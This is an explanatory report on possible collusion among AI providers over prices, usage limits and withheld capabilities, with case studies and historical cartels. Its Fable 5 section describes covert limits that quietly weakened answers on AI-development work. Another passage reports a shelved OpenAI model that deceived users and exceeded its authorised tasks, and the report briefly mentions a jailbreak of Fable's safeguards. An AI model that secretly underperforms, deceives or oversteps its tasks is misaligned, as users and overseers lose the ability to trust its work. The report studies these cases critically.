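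At the middle of each range, an hour of Sonnet 4 cost about 8 cents on the Pro plan, 11 cents on the $100 plan and 13 cents on the $200 plan. The complaint alleges that Anthropic advertised the $200 plan as a 50% saving over the $100 plan.

Anthropic argues that the multiples apply to each five-hour session and that it "never promised" fixed usage rates (Law360, *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*). In November 2026 a magistrate judge, Alex Tse, let the central claims go ahead, reasoning that people who pay by the month could plausibly expect five or 20 times more usage per month (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Motion to Dismiss*). Anthropic had disclosed the per-session meaning on a help page, but Tse objected that this was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max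 ad claims, report says*).

The claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract survived, as did one plaintiff's claim under a state consumer law. Tse dismissed several others, including the claim that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits in the middle of billing periods, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so nobody has yet ruled that Anthropic misled anyone.

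A week before the ruling, Anthropic renamed the two plans Max and Ultra but left their prices and weekly allowances unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Citing Anthropic's help pages, 林 (2026) reports in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* that Max's weekly allowance is five times Pro's and Ultra's is ten times Pro's. On those figures, all three plans cost $20 per Pro-sized weekly allowance, so heavy users get no volume discount.

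*Kahn* concerns one firm's advertising, and nobody in the case alleges collusion. It is relevant because identical fees can hide very different prices. Megalaa, Kan and Patel concluded in 2026 that Anthropic's subscriptions offered more than five times the value of OpenAI's, when both companies had $100 and $200 plans. Two companies whose real prices differ by a factor of five are not fixing prices in a way that would help them much.

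OpenAI and Anthropic also compete over usage allowances. About a day after OpenAI doubled its Pro limits in October 2026, Anthropic dropped the five-hour cap for verified Ultra accounts. The OpenAI executive in charge of ChatGPT replied to Anthropic's announcement that it had better announce a 28-day reset period, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026). Scarce capacity, which both companies had blamed for earlier restrictions, explains these changes better than an agreement between them does. If they had agreed to keep allowances small, OpenAI would have had a reason to wait out its customers' complaints instead of giving in within weeks.

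### What developers pay by the token

Token prices are easier to compare because providers post them. The table lists the three leading companies' launch prices for successive flagship models, in dollars per million tokens. Input is the text a customer sends, and output is the text the model writes. Google's prices are for requests of up to 200,000 tokens.

| Model | Launch | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
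| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | November 2023 | $10 | $30 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | $15 | $75 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | $5 | $15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Spring 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | $2 | $12 |
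| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |

In August 2025 Anthropic's flagship model cost 12 times as much as OpenAI's for input tokens and 7.5 times as much for output tokens. A cartel can charge more for better products, but differences this large suggest little agreement on prices. Three months later Anthropic cut its flagship price by two-thirds.

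In one case, two providers' prices match exactly. GPT-5 launched at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI was following Google to a lower price, and its input price was a quarter of what it first charged for GPT-4o. Competition should produce price cuts like this.

The end of 2025 gives more reason for suspicion. Google's new flagship cost 60% more than its predecessor for input and 20% more for output. Within a month, OpenAI raised both of its prices by 40%. On their own, these increases resemble the parallel increase that A and B made when they went to $25. But OpenAI did not copy Google's prices, both companies were selling better models than before, and Anthropic made its large cut between the two increases. Nothing about the two increases was as strange as the example in *Twombly*.

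Prices for the top models did not fall steadily. Until Anthropic cut prices in September 2026, cached input cost twice as much on Claude Fable 5.1 as on Opus 4.5.

### The price of a fixed level of capability

Launch prices mix two things, because each new flagship is also a better product. Epoch AI separated them by taking the score that an older model had reached on a test and tracking the price of reaching it. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. Across tests and score levels the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were also the most recent, and Epoch warns that they may not last. (The data end in March 2025.)

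The fall in prices per token can exaggerate how much users save, since newer models often use more tokens by writing out long reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of getting a problem right fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. Du estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold overall from 2020 to 2026.

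Most of the fall in prices comes from new models. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes that companies tend not to reprice older models, so an old model's price can stay the same for years without collusion.

Falling prices do not rule out a cartel, because costs may be falling faster. Suppose the cost of serving a million tokens drops from $10 to $1 while the price drops from $12 to $4. Customers pay a third of what they used to, but the markup over cost has risen from 20% to 300%. To measure the markup, an outsider would need each model's costs, which providers do not publish.

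*How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* suggests that cheap open models pulled down the prices of later closed ones from about May 2024. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* lists the Chinese model DeepSeek v2 at $0.14 per million input tokens when GPT-4 still cost $30, and attributes the price cuts of that period to fierce competition. If incumbents could cut prices when a cheap rival arrived, they were probably earning a margin before. But a company with the best product can earn a margin without colluding, and the wide gaps between flagship prices suggest that the margins came from better products.

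In June 2026 the providers were also trying to undercut one another's high prices. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accused of Misleading Users Over Soaring AI Costs in New Lawsuit* reported that Microsoft was promoting a new model as comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at a lower cost, and that OpenAI was considering significant cuts to its token prices. Companies with an understanding on price would not normally advertise that they were undercutting each other.

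### Bryant v. Microsoft

Nobody has found an agreement behind the matching $20 plans. In *Bryant v. Microsoft*, by contrast, Microsoft and OpenAI did have a contract, and Microsoft's 2024 annual report described its cloud service, Azure, as OpenAI's exclusive provider. The dispute is about the contract's effect on prices.

Eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in October 2025. Their complaint calls Microsoft and OpenAI competitors because Microsoft sells its own assistant, Copilot. It alleges that Microsoft used the exclusivity clause to deprive OpenAI of computing power, so that ChatGPT subscribers overpaid for a slower and weaker service while Microsoft got Copilot ready. OpenAI is not a defendant.

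The complaint alleges that in February 2025, during a price war that DeepSeek set off, OpenAI's token prices were 100 to 200 times those of its competitors. It also alleges that OpenAI's prices immediately fell by 80% when Microsoft let it buy computing from Google in June 2025. The plaintiffs treat the drop as a natural experiment, in which only one cause changes.

Other things also changed. The 80% cut applied to one reasoning model, o3, and came a couple of months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro at a much lower price than o3's. The 100- to 200-fold price gap depends heavily on which models one compares, since OpenAI's most expensive models were not close substitutes for the cheapest Chinese ones. The plaintiffs bought subscriptions, not tokens. The subscription price was $20 before, during and after the alleged squeeze, so their loss has to consist of lower quality, which is harder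 to measure. Anthropic, which was not tied to Azure, also charged $20, either because that was a normal price or because OpenAI's inflated price let Anthropic charge more too.

Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration, and called it devoid of fact and economic sense, according to Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. One economic reason to doubt the claim is that Microsoft had a financial interest in OpenAI, and so a reason to want ChatGPT to grow. At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft argued that the subscribers' injury was indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). Its lawyers said that OpenAI alone set the prices, and that the contract covered cloud services while the alleged harm was in consumer AI. TechRadar's *'A secret agreement'* quotes their position that this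 was "not a horizontal per se illegal agreement", meaning that a contract between a supplier and its customer should be judged under the rule of reason.

The judge, P. Casey Pitts, later refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, leaving a narrower suit, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. He ruled on what the subscribers pleaded, not on whether Microsoft ever held back computing power.

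In April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported. That right is separate from the clause in this lawsuit, which concerns where OpenAI could buy its computing.

### Can a company that loses money be in a cartel?

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of its securities filing. Companies form price cartels to earn more than competition allows, so the loss is some evidence against a successful cartel. The evidence is weaker than it looks because an operating loss includes the cost of developing the next model as well as serving current customers.

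Suppose a provider collects $100 and spends $59 of it on development, in line with Menlo Ventures' estimate. If serving customers costs $40 and everything else $4, the provider loses $3, about the same proportion as Anthropic did. Yet it still charges two and a half times what it costs to serve its customers. Rivals that colluded on price while competing on quality could have accounts like these. Losses may even be a motive to collude, since each company wants to ease the pressure to spend but can't safely cut back on its own.

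High margins would not prove collusion either, since a provider whose customers are slow to switch can charge a high price on its own.

Anthropic mainly blamed its loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing, so it was paying a premium for the capacity to sell more. Cartels raise prices by selling less than competing firms would, which makes the reason for the loss better evidence against collusion than its size.

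## Have AI providers held back capabilities or degraded their products?

A provider can give customers less than its model can do without changing its prices or usage limits. Frontier providers did this several times in 2026. In most cases one company made the decision alone and announced it, but two cases involved contact between competitors.

### Why one firm would weaken its own product

In *Damaged Goods* (1996), Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee explained that a manufacturer sometimes pays extra to make a good product worse, so that it can sell the worse version cheaply without losing customers who will pay more for the good one. One of their examples is IBM's LaserPrinter E, a cheap version of a standard printer. It was essentially the same machine, with added instructions that made it pause and print at half the speed.

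Suppose a provider's model costs $10 a month per subscriber to serve, with or without restrictions. Its potential customers value the two versions as follows.

| Customers | Value of the full version | Value of the restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million professionals | $100 | $30 |
| 2 million casual users | $30 | $25 |

If the provider sells only the full version, its best price is $100, at which only the professionals buy and it earns a profit of $90 million. At $30 everyone would buy, but the profit would be only $60 million. Suppose it adds the restricted version at $25. Professionals could gain $5 by switching to it, so the provider can charge at most $95 for the full version. Its profit rises to $115 million, the professionals save $5 each, and the casual users get a model they would otherwise not have bought.

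Customers fare worse if there are four million casual users instead of two million. Without a restricted version, the provider would sell the full version to everyone at $30. Adding the restricted version raises its profit from $100 million to $145 million, and professionals pay $95 for the full version instead of $30.

Neither price would last if a rival sold an equally good full version at $30, because the professionals would switch to it. To keep both prices, the provider needs either a better model than its rivals have or an understanding that its rivals will also keep their best models out of cheap plans.

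Kenneth Arrow gave a different reason to hold back in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose an incumbent earns $100 million a month from its current model, and a better one would earn $130 million. Releasing the better model would add only $30 million a month to the incumbent's earnings, but it would bring a newcomer $130 million. If development costs the equivalent of $50 million a month, only the newcomer will build the model.

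But if the incumbent expects the newcomer to go ahead, its old profit will disappear anyway, so it has as much to gain from the new model as the newcomer does. Frontier providers are mostly in this position, since each has close rivals. Collusion on capabilities would let them count on one another to wait, so each would again have the weaker incentive to innovate that Arrow described. A provider that holds back a valuable capability on its own probably has another reason, such as a shortage of chips, fear of misuse or a government order.

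### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public because it was so good at hacking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Madhavi Singh writes in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the model found thousands of security flaws in a single day, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave this version, Mythos Preview, to Project Glasswing, a consortium of more than 40 members that maintain critical internet infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Members could use the model only to find and fix flaws, and were to share sensitive information and best practices with one another.

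Singh argues that the consortium risks violating section 1 of the Sherman Act. Its members act together, so the agreement that plaintiffs usually struggle to prove already exists. She sees two possible offences. The first is the exchange of information itself, because 40 of the world's most powerful firms share technical data in private. The Justice Department challenged an information exchange in the Agri Stats case. The second is a group boycott, because Google can secure its browser before smaller competitors can secure theirs, and CrowdStrike has a tool that smaller security firms lack.

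The boycott argument depends on who kept the others out. US law has generally left a company free to choose its own customers since *United States v. Colgate* (1919). If Anthropic alone chose the members, it was deciding whom to supply, but if the members had a say and used it to exclude competitors, they made an agreement. Singh notes that the criteria for membership are unclear, and she has no evidence that members excluded competitors. Even if they did, the per se rule might not apply. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a buying group that had expelled a member, absent proof that the group had market power or controlled something competitors needed. Excluded firms could argue that competitors needed a model able to find flaws nobody else had found.

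The harm Singh describes would occur in the markets for browsers and security software, not in the market for AI models. Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI, belongs to the consortium, but OpenAI does not. An understanding between Google and Anthropic to withhold models would require Google to promise something about its Gemini models, and Singh does not suggest that it did. Regular contact between the two companies could still make such a promise easier to arrange, which is a reason for her proposal that the Justice Department review the consortium's rules.

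Singh also reports a suspicion that the secrecy was marketing. OpenAI had called its GPT-2 model potentially too dangerous to release, and the large-scale harms did not occur. Later findings make that suspicion less plausible for Mythos. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

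### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safety measures, the two have the same trained parameters. A small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a filter caught a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

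The two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, performed nearly equally on subjects the filters didn't cover. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, Fable 5 80% and Opus 4.8 69.2%. The filters mattered more on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. They interrupted 20.9% of Fable's attempts, and Fable scored 84.3% against 88% for Mythos. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

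This looks like a damaged good, since Anthropic added something to the full product to make the cheaper one. But price discrimination doesn't explain it well, because Anthropic selected buyers of the full version by vetting them, not by charging more. Some evidence also supports the safety reasons. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

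The first version of the card described a fourth set of limits, which users would not see. These applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (building the most advanced language models), such as work on pipelines for the first stage of training, systems that spread training over many computers, and AI chip design. Fable would still answer such requests, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three general methods for this: changing the user's prompt, adding a signal to the model's internal calculations to steer its behaviour, and attaching a small set of extra trained parameters.

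Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations were of average size, they would account for less than 0.1% of all traffic, so at least 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. If they were ten times the average size, at least 3% of their requests would.

Customers learned of the limits only because some of them read the system card. Understanding AI reported that the passage was on page 13. A reader quoted it within an hour of a Hacker News thread titled *System Card* opening. Another reader, Jonathon Ready, wrote a post about it, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shared in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. To detect the limits without the disclosure, an outsider would have had to compare Fable's answers with those of an unrestricted version, which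 was not for sale.

The criticism came from people who usually disagree about AI safety. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without the user's knowledge is misaligned, meaning it does not do what its users intend. He accepted that Anthropic could restrict dangerous subjects openly, but asked why AI research did not get the same visible filter. He thought the measure looked more like a defence of Anthropic's competitive position. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage". He wrote that it strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

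Anthropic reversed the policy late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised. Flagged requests about frontier development would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice each time. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible filter until they find a way round it, so the filter has to catch more requests, including more harmless ones. Hidden limits, it said, could be narrower and quicker to launch.

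The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that this was the real reason but thinks it was a bad trade-off. He argues that visible limits would do less damage, even if they triggered ten times as often, than rare hidden ones that make every researcher with a strange result suspect sabotage. He also points out that every AI company suppresses some outputs without telling users, for example by training models to avoid sexual content.

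Anthropic's reasons for wanting to limit help with AI development at all are harder to determine. In the card, Anthropic says it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but was uncertain how severe that risk is. It also says the model fell well short of its own engineers and did not cross its threshold for dangerous acceleration of AI research. Thezvi notes the tension between limiting a capability for safety reasons and judging it to be below that threshold. But the threshold is very high, and a model could really help a competitor long before reaching it. Wanting to protect either its lead or the public would have led Anthropic to the same rule, and thezvi thinks it probably had some of each motive.

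Either way, the hidden limits were the opposite of collusion, because they made Anthropic's product worse for its competitors. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. A US antitrust case against the limits would more likely rest on the law against monopolies than on the law against collusion.

In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argues that a company's ability to treat its users this way and still lead the market is a sign of concentrated power. The speed of the reversal suggests that customers had some power too, at least once they knew. They still didn't get everything they wanted. Lambert continued to object to the restriction on AI research, and the biology filter was so broad that Understanding AI set it off by asking "What is protein?" Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*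 that the alternative to a broad filter was delaying the model.

Goldman recalls that in 2026, before Fable, Anthropic quietly changed its Claude Code programming tool, and developers complained that the tool had become worse.

### Limits at OpenAI and Moonshot

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The same day, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

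This is parallel conduct by the two leading providers, involving a capability that many security firms want to buy. The matching dates mean little, because Anthropic had restricted its Mythos models since April. OpenAI cited the level its own model had reached, and each company would face blame if a criminal used its model for a serious attack. Nobody has produced evidence that the two discussed the restrictions.

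OpenAI then shelved a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

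Because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it competed with an older model for some weeks. Arrow's incumbent would accept that only if it expected its rivals to wait as well, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A company that colluded on the pace of releases would have had little reason to hold back alone. Shelving the model was also partly ordinary quality control, since its reported faults, deceiving users and exceeding instructions, would have hurt sales.

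The Chinese developer Moonshot used a different method, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, roughly doubling its failure rate. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so customers still got a model that was far better at hacking than the previous one.

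Anthropic can filter customers' use of its model because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so users can run it without a filter. A developer of open-weight models that wants to withhold a skill has to weaken the model itself, and then no customer can get the full version by paying more or passing vetting. Moonshot announced that it had weakened the model, so customers knew what they were missing.

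### Limits that the US government imposed or requested

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic shut off the models for everyone. It said the government had cited national security without giving specific details, according to a Reuters report quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026).

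According to Ball (2026) in *Leviathan Waking*, officials learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards, and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. Anthropic did not, and the government imposed export controls covering everyone who was not a US person. Anthropic could not check which users that included, so it had to withdraw both models worldwide. Ball stresses that outsiders knew little, including how serious the jailbreak was and how clearly the officials had explained it.

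The models returned on 1 July. For those 19 days Anthropic's rivals did not have to compete with its best product, so they benefited as they might have from a cartel. But the export order left Anthropic no choice about withdrawing the models, so the withdrawal could not have been the result of an agreement with rivals.

The government requested the other limit that summer but did not order it. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model in response. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The article treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

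A government request protects companies less than an order does if several comply together, but OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 alone. The framework could produce a harder case if officials asked each provider to delay a type of model and told each that its competitors had accepted. The government would then play the role of the Texas cinema chain in *Interstate Circuit*, and each provider might be able to wait safely, knowing that the others were waiting too. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. The Information (2026) reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

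### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published identical statements, apart from the order of the company names. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that neither company will publish its methods.

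This case comes closest to the definition of collusion on withheld capabilities. Two direct competitors both held something back, and they plainly communicated, since they wrote the same paragraphs. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the administration also coordinated with the companies to calm the public after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

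It falls short because the companies were barely competing over what they withheld. Neither sells attacks on cryptography, and a customer gains nothing if one of them publishes an attack before banks and websites can replace the vulnerable algorithms. Each also had enough reason to keep quiet on its own. Anthropic's earlier behaviour supports this. In July it published its attacks on HAWK and on a weakened form of the AES cipher. Unlike the withheld findings, those attacks could do little harm, because they did not affect any system in use.

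Secrecy of this kind works only if everyone who has the finding keeps it secret, so the companies had a public-interest reason to talk to each other as well as to the government. The same would be true of a joint decision to withhold a dangerous model. A court would ask whether the companies had agreed to more than safety required.

An agreement between the two companies could affect customers if it covered their models. Both companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. If each company designed its own safeguards, that would be parallel conduct, and customers could compare the results. If they decided together which skills to block, or when to release the unreleased models, they would be agreeing on the quality and timing of what they sell. The statement does not say that they did.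 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to a summary on Digg, but the companies announced no pause in their statement.

### Which cases fit collusion?

The table sorts the cases by who made the decision and what others knew about it. "None known" means no evidence of contact about the limit has become public.

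| Case (2026) | Who decided | Contact between rivals | What customers knew | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing only | Anthropic | Google and other members share security information | Announced | Hacking risk |
| Fable 5, visible filters | Anthropic | None known | A notice with each flagged request | Misuse and distillation |
| Fable 5, hidden limits | Anthropic | None known | One passage in the system card | Risk of speeding up less careful developers |
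| Astra, strongest hacking skills | OpenAI | None known | Announced | "Critical" cybersecurity level |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved | OpenAI | None known | Reported before the planned release | Failed alignment standards |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weaker hacking skills | Moonshot | None known | Announced | Hacking risk |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn | US government | None known | Announced, without details | National security |
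| GPT-5.6, limited release | OpenAI, at the government's request | None known | Publicly reported | The government's request |
| Cryptographic findings | Anthropic and OpenAI, consulting the government | Yes | Announced, without the methods | Time for defenders to act |

None of these cases shows rivals agreeing to benefit themselves by selling customers less. Only two involve known contact between rivals. Project Glasswing gave a rival more access to Anthropic's model, and the serious complaint comes from excluded firms in other markets. The cryptography statement is an open agreement about publicity, and probably about secrecy, and Anthropic's earlier conduct makes the stated safety reason believable. The hidden limits in Fable 5 deceived customers most, but they were aimed at rivals and were not part of an agreement with them.

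Tacit collusion is harder to rule out, and the restrictions on hacking skills are where it is most likely. OpenAI and Anthropic may each find it easier to turn away security customers because the other does the same. If that were the only reason for the restrictions, a third company that sold these skills without restrictions should lead both to loosen theirs. Moonshot came close to doing this when it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still scored 81% on the hacking test after the cuts. Five days later, Anthropic launched its next model, again in separate Fable and Mythos versions. This suggests Anthropic had its own reasons for keeping the versions separate, but five days is too short for a change of plan, and security firms may not consider Kimi a good enough substitute to put pressure on either company.

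## What did past technology cartels do to quality and innovation?

AI providers decided independently on most of the limits they placed on their products in 2026. By contrast, light-bulb makers in the 1920s and German carmakers in 2009 agreed with their rivals to hold back quality, and in 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of doing the same with smog devices. Agreements on prices and recruitment in other technology industries were easier to police.

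### The 1,000-hour light bulb

In 1924 the main lamp makers outside the United States, including Osram of Germany, Philips of the Netherlands and Compagnie des Lampes of France, signed a convention that gave each its own sales territory. They pooled their patents and set up a Geneva company, Phoebus, to run the arrangement. Bright (1949), in *The Electric-Lamp Industry*, puts the cartel's share of European production at 80 to 90% until the Second World War. General Electric, the largest American maker, never officially joined, but it helped set up the convention through a British subsidiary and owned shares in most of the leading members, including about 21% of Osram and 12% of Philips in 1940.

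Members also agreed on how long a bulb should last. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) quotes the historian Markus Krajewski, who found that the cartel aimed for 1,000 hours when household bulbs could burn for 2,500 or more. The average life of members' standard bulb fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in the 1933–34 business year. A household therefore needed about 49% more bulbs for the same hours of light.

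Any one member could have won customers with a longer-lasting bulb. To prevent this, every factory had to send samples regularly to a laboratory in Switzerland and pay a fine if the bulbs lasted longer or shorter than the standard. Some members got around this by selling bulbs designed for a higher voltage, which run cooler and last longer on an ordinary supply. Phoebus noticed this in its voltage statistics, and Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained to an International General Electric executive about "a very dangerous practice". Even with tests and fines, by 1934 members had made only about three-quarters of the cut in bulb life from 1,800 hours to 1,000.

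In the United States, General Electric controlled its competitors through patent licences. Judge Phillip Forman (1949) set out the terms the government complained of in *United States v. General Electric Co*. Westinghouse, the second-largest bulb maker, paid a royalty of 1% on sales up to a quota and 30% on sales above that. Smaller licensees paid an extra 20% on sales more than 5% over their quotas, and had to open their books and factories to General Electric. If Westinghouse's margin was below 30%, it would lose money on every bulb above its quota, so General Electric would not have needed to threaten a price war.

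The cartel was publicly known, and the League of Nations discussed the lamp makers' agreements in a 1930 review. The evidence about bulb life came out later. The US government sued General Electric in 1941, and in 1949 Forman held that the company had broken the Sherman Act, partly because of its role in Phoebus. Krajewski found the members' internal letters after requesting Osram's files from a Berlin archive in the late 1990s, according to Little Green Footballs' *The Story Behind the Story Behind 'The Great Lightbulb Conspiracy'*.

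The cartel's members had extended their agreements to 1955, but the war ended the cartel because they could not coordinate across enemy lines after 1939. Some coordination continued in Britain, where the trade minister reported in Hansard (1951), the record of Parliament, that members of the lamp makers' association still agreed on which types of lamp to make. In 1953 Forman ordered General Electric to open its lamp patents to everyone, which Time's *Government* called the first order of its kind in a contested antitrust suit.

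### Was the shorter life a technical improvement?

Lamp makers said that better light required a shorter bulb life. A hotter filament turns more of its electricity into light but burns out sooner. By the usual engineering rules of thumb, raising the voltage by 1% gives 3.4% more light, uses 1.6% more power and shortens the bulb's life by about 12%.

On those figures, a bulb that lasts 2,500 hours would need about 68 watts to give the same light as a 60-watt bulb that lasts 1,000 hours. Over its life, it would use about 20 kilowatt-hours more electricity than 1,000-hour bulbs would over the same time, but save the customer one and a half replacement bulbs. The 1,000-hour bulb is therefore the better buy if a bulb costs less than the price of about 13.5 kilowatt-hours, or $1.35 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

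The UK's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission accepted this kind of argument in its 1951 report on electric lamps. It found that British bulbs had been designed to last 1,000 hours before the cartel existed, that any standard life had to be a compromise, and that the charge of deliberately shortening bulb life was "misconceived". *Incandescent Light Bulb Lifetime*, a forum post that defends the standard, adds that shops sold 2,500-hour bulbs for places where replacement was difficult, but few people bought them.

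But the best life for a bulb also depends on its price. On the same figures, a life of 1,000 hours is cheapest for the customer when a bulb costs as much as about 8 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and 1,800 hours is cheapest when it costs as much as about 16. Bright reports that prices were particularly high in the Netherlands and Germany, where the cartel was strongest. By raising prices, the cartel gave customers a reason to want longer-lasting bulbs, but its members fined one another for making them.

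Krajewski also found that members researched ways to shorten bulb life but did not look for bulbs that were both brighter and longer-lasting. One General Electric project aimed to make torch bulbs last only about as long as their batteries. Forman accepted that a lamp's life and its light are inseparable, but found that General Electric set lamp life mainly for profit. Even so, the 1,000-hour standard may have suited many households. The fines are harder to defend, unless customers would otherwise have chosen long-lived bulbs without noticing the extra electricity those bulbs use.

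### Smog devices in Los Angeles

The US government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to clean exhaust fumes. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had cooperated to hold such devices back. The alleged conspiracy had run since 1953, according to The Pop History Dig. Time's *Autos* reports that the department also named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but did not sue them.

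The government alleged that the carmakers had eliminated competition in developing, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents on it from outsiders. Under a 1955 agreement, they licensed their pollution-control patents to one another. This could discourage investment without any monitoring, because a company that spent heavily on a better device would have to let its rivals use the patents and so had little to gain by being first. In the repeated game described earlier, a shared licence almost eliminates the cheater's head start.

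Sharing patents can also speed up development, because companies don't each have to invent the same valve. But few drivers would pay for devices that cleaned the air for everyone, so the companies had little reason to develop them quickly unless a regulator or a rival forced them to.

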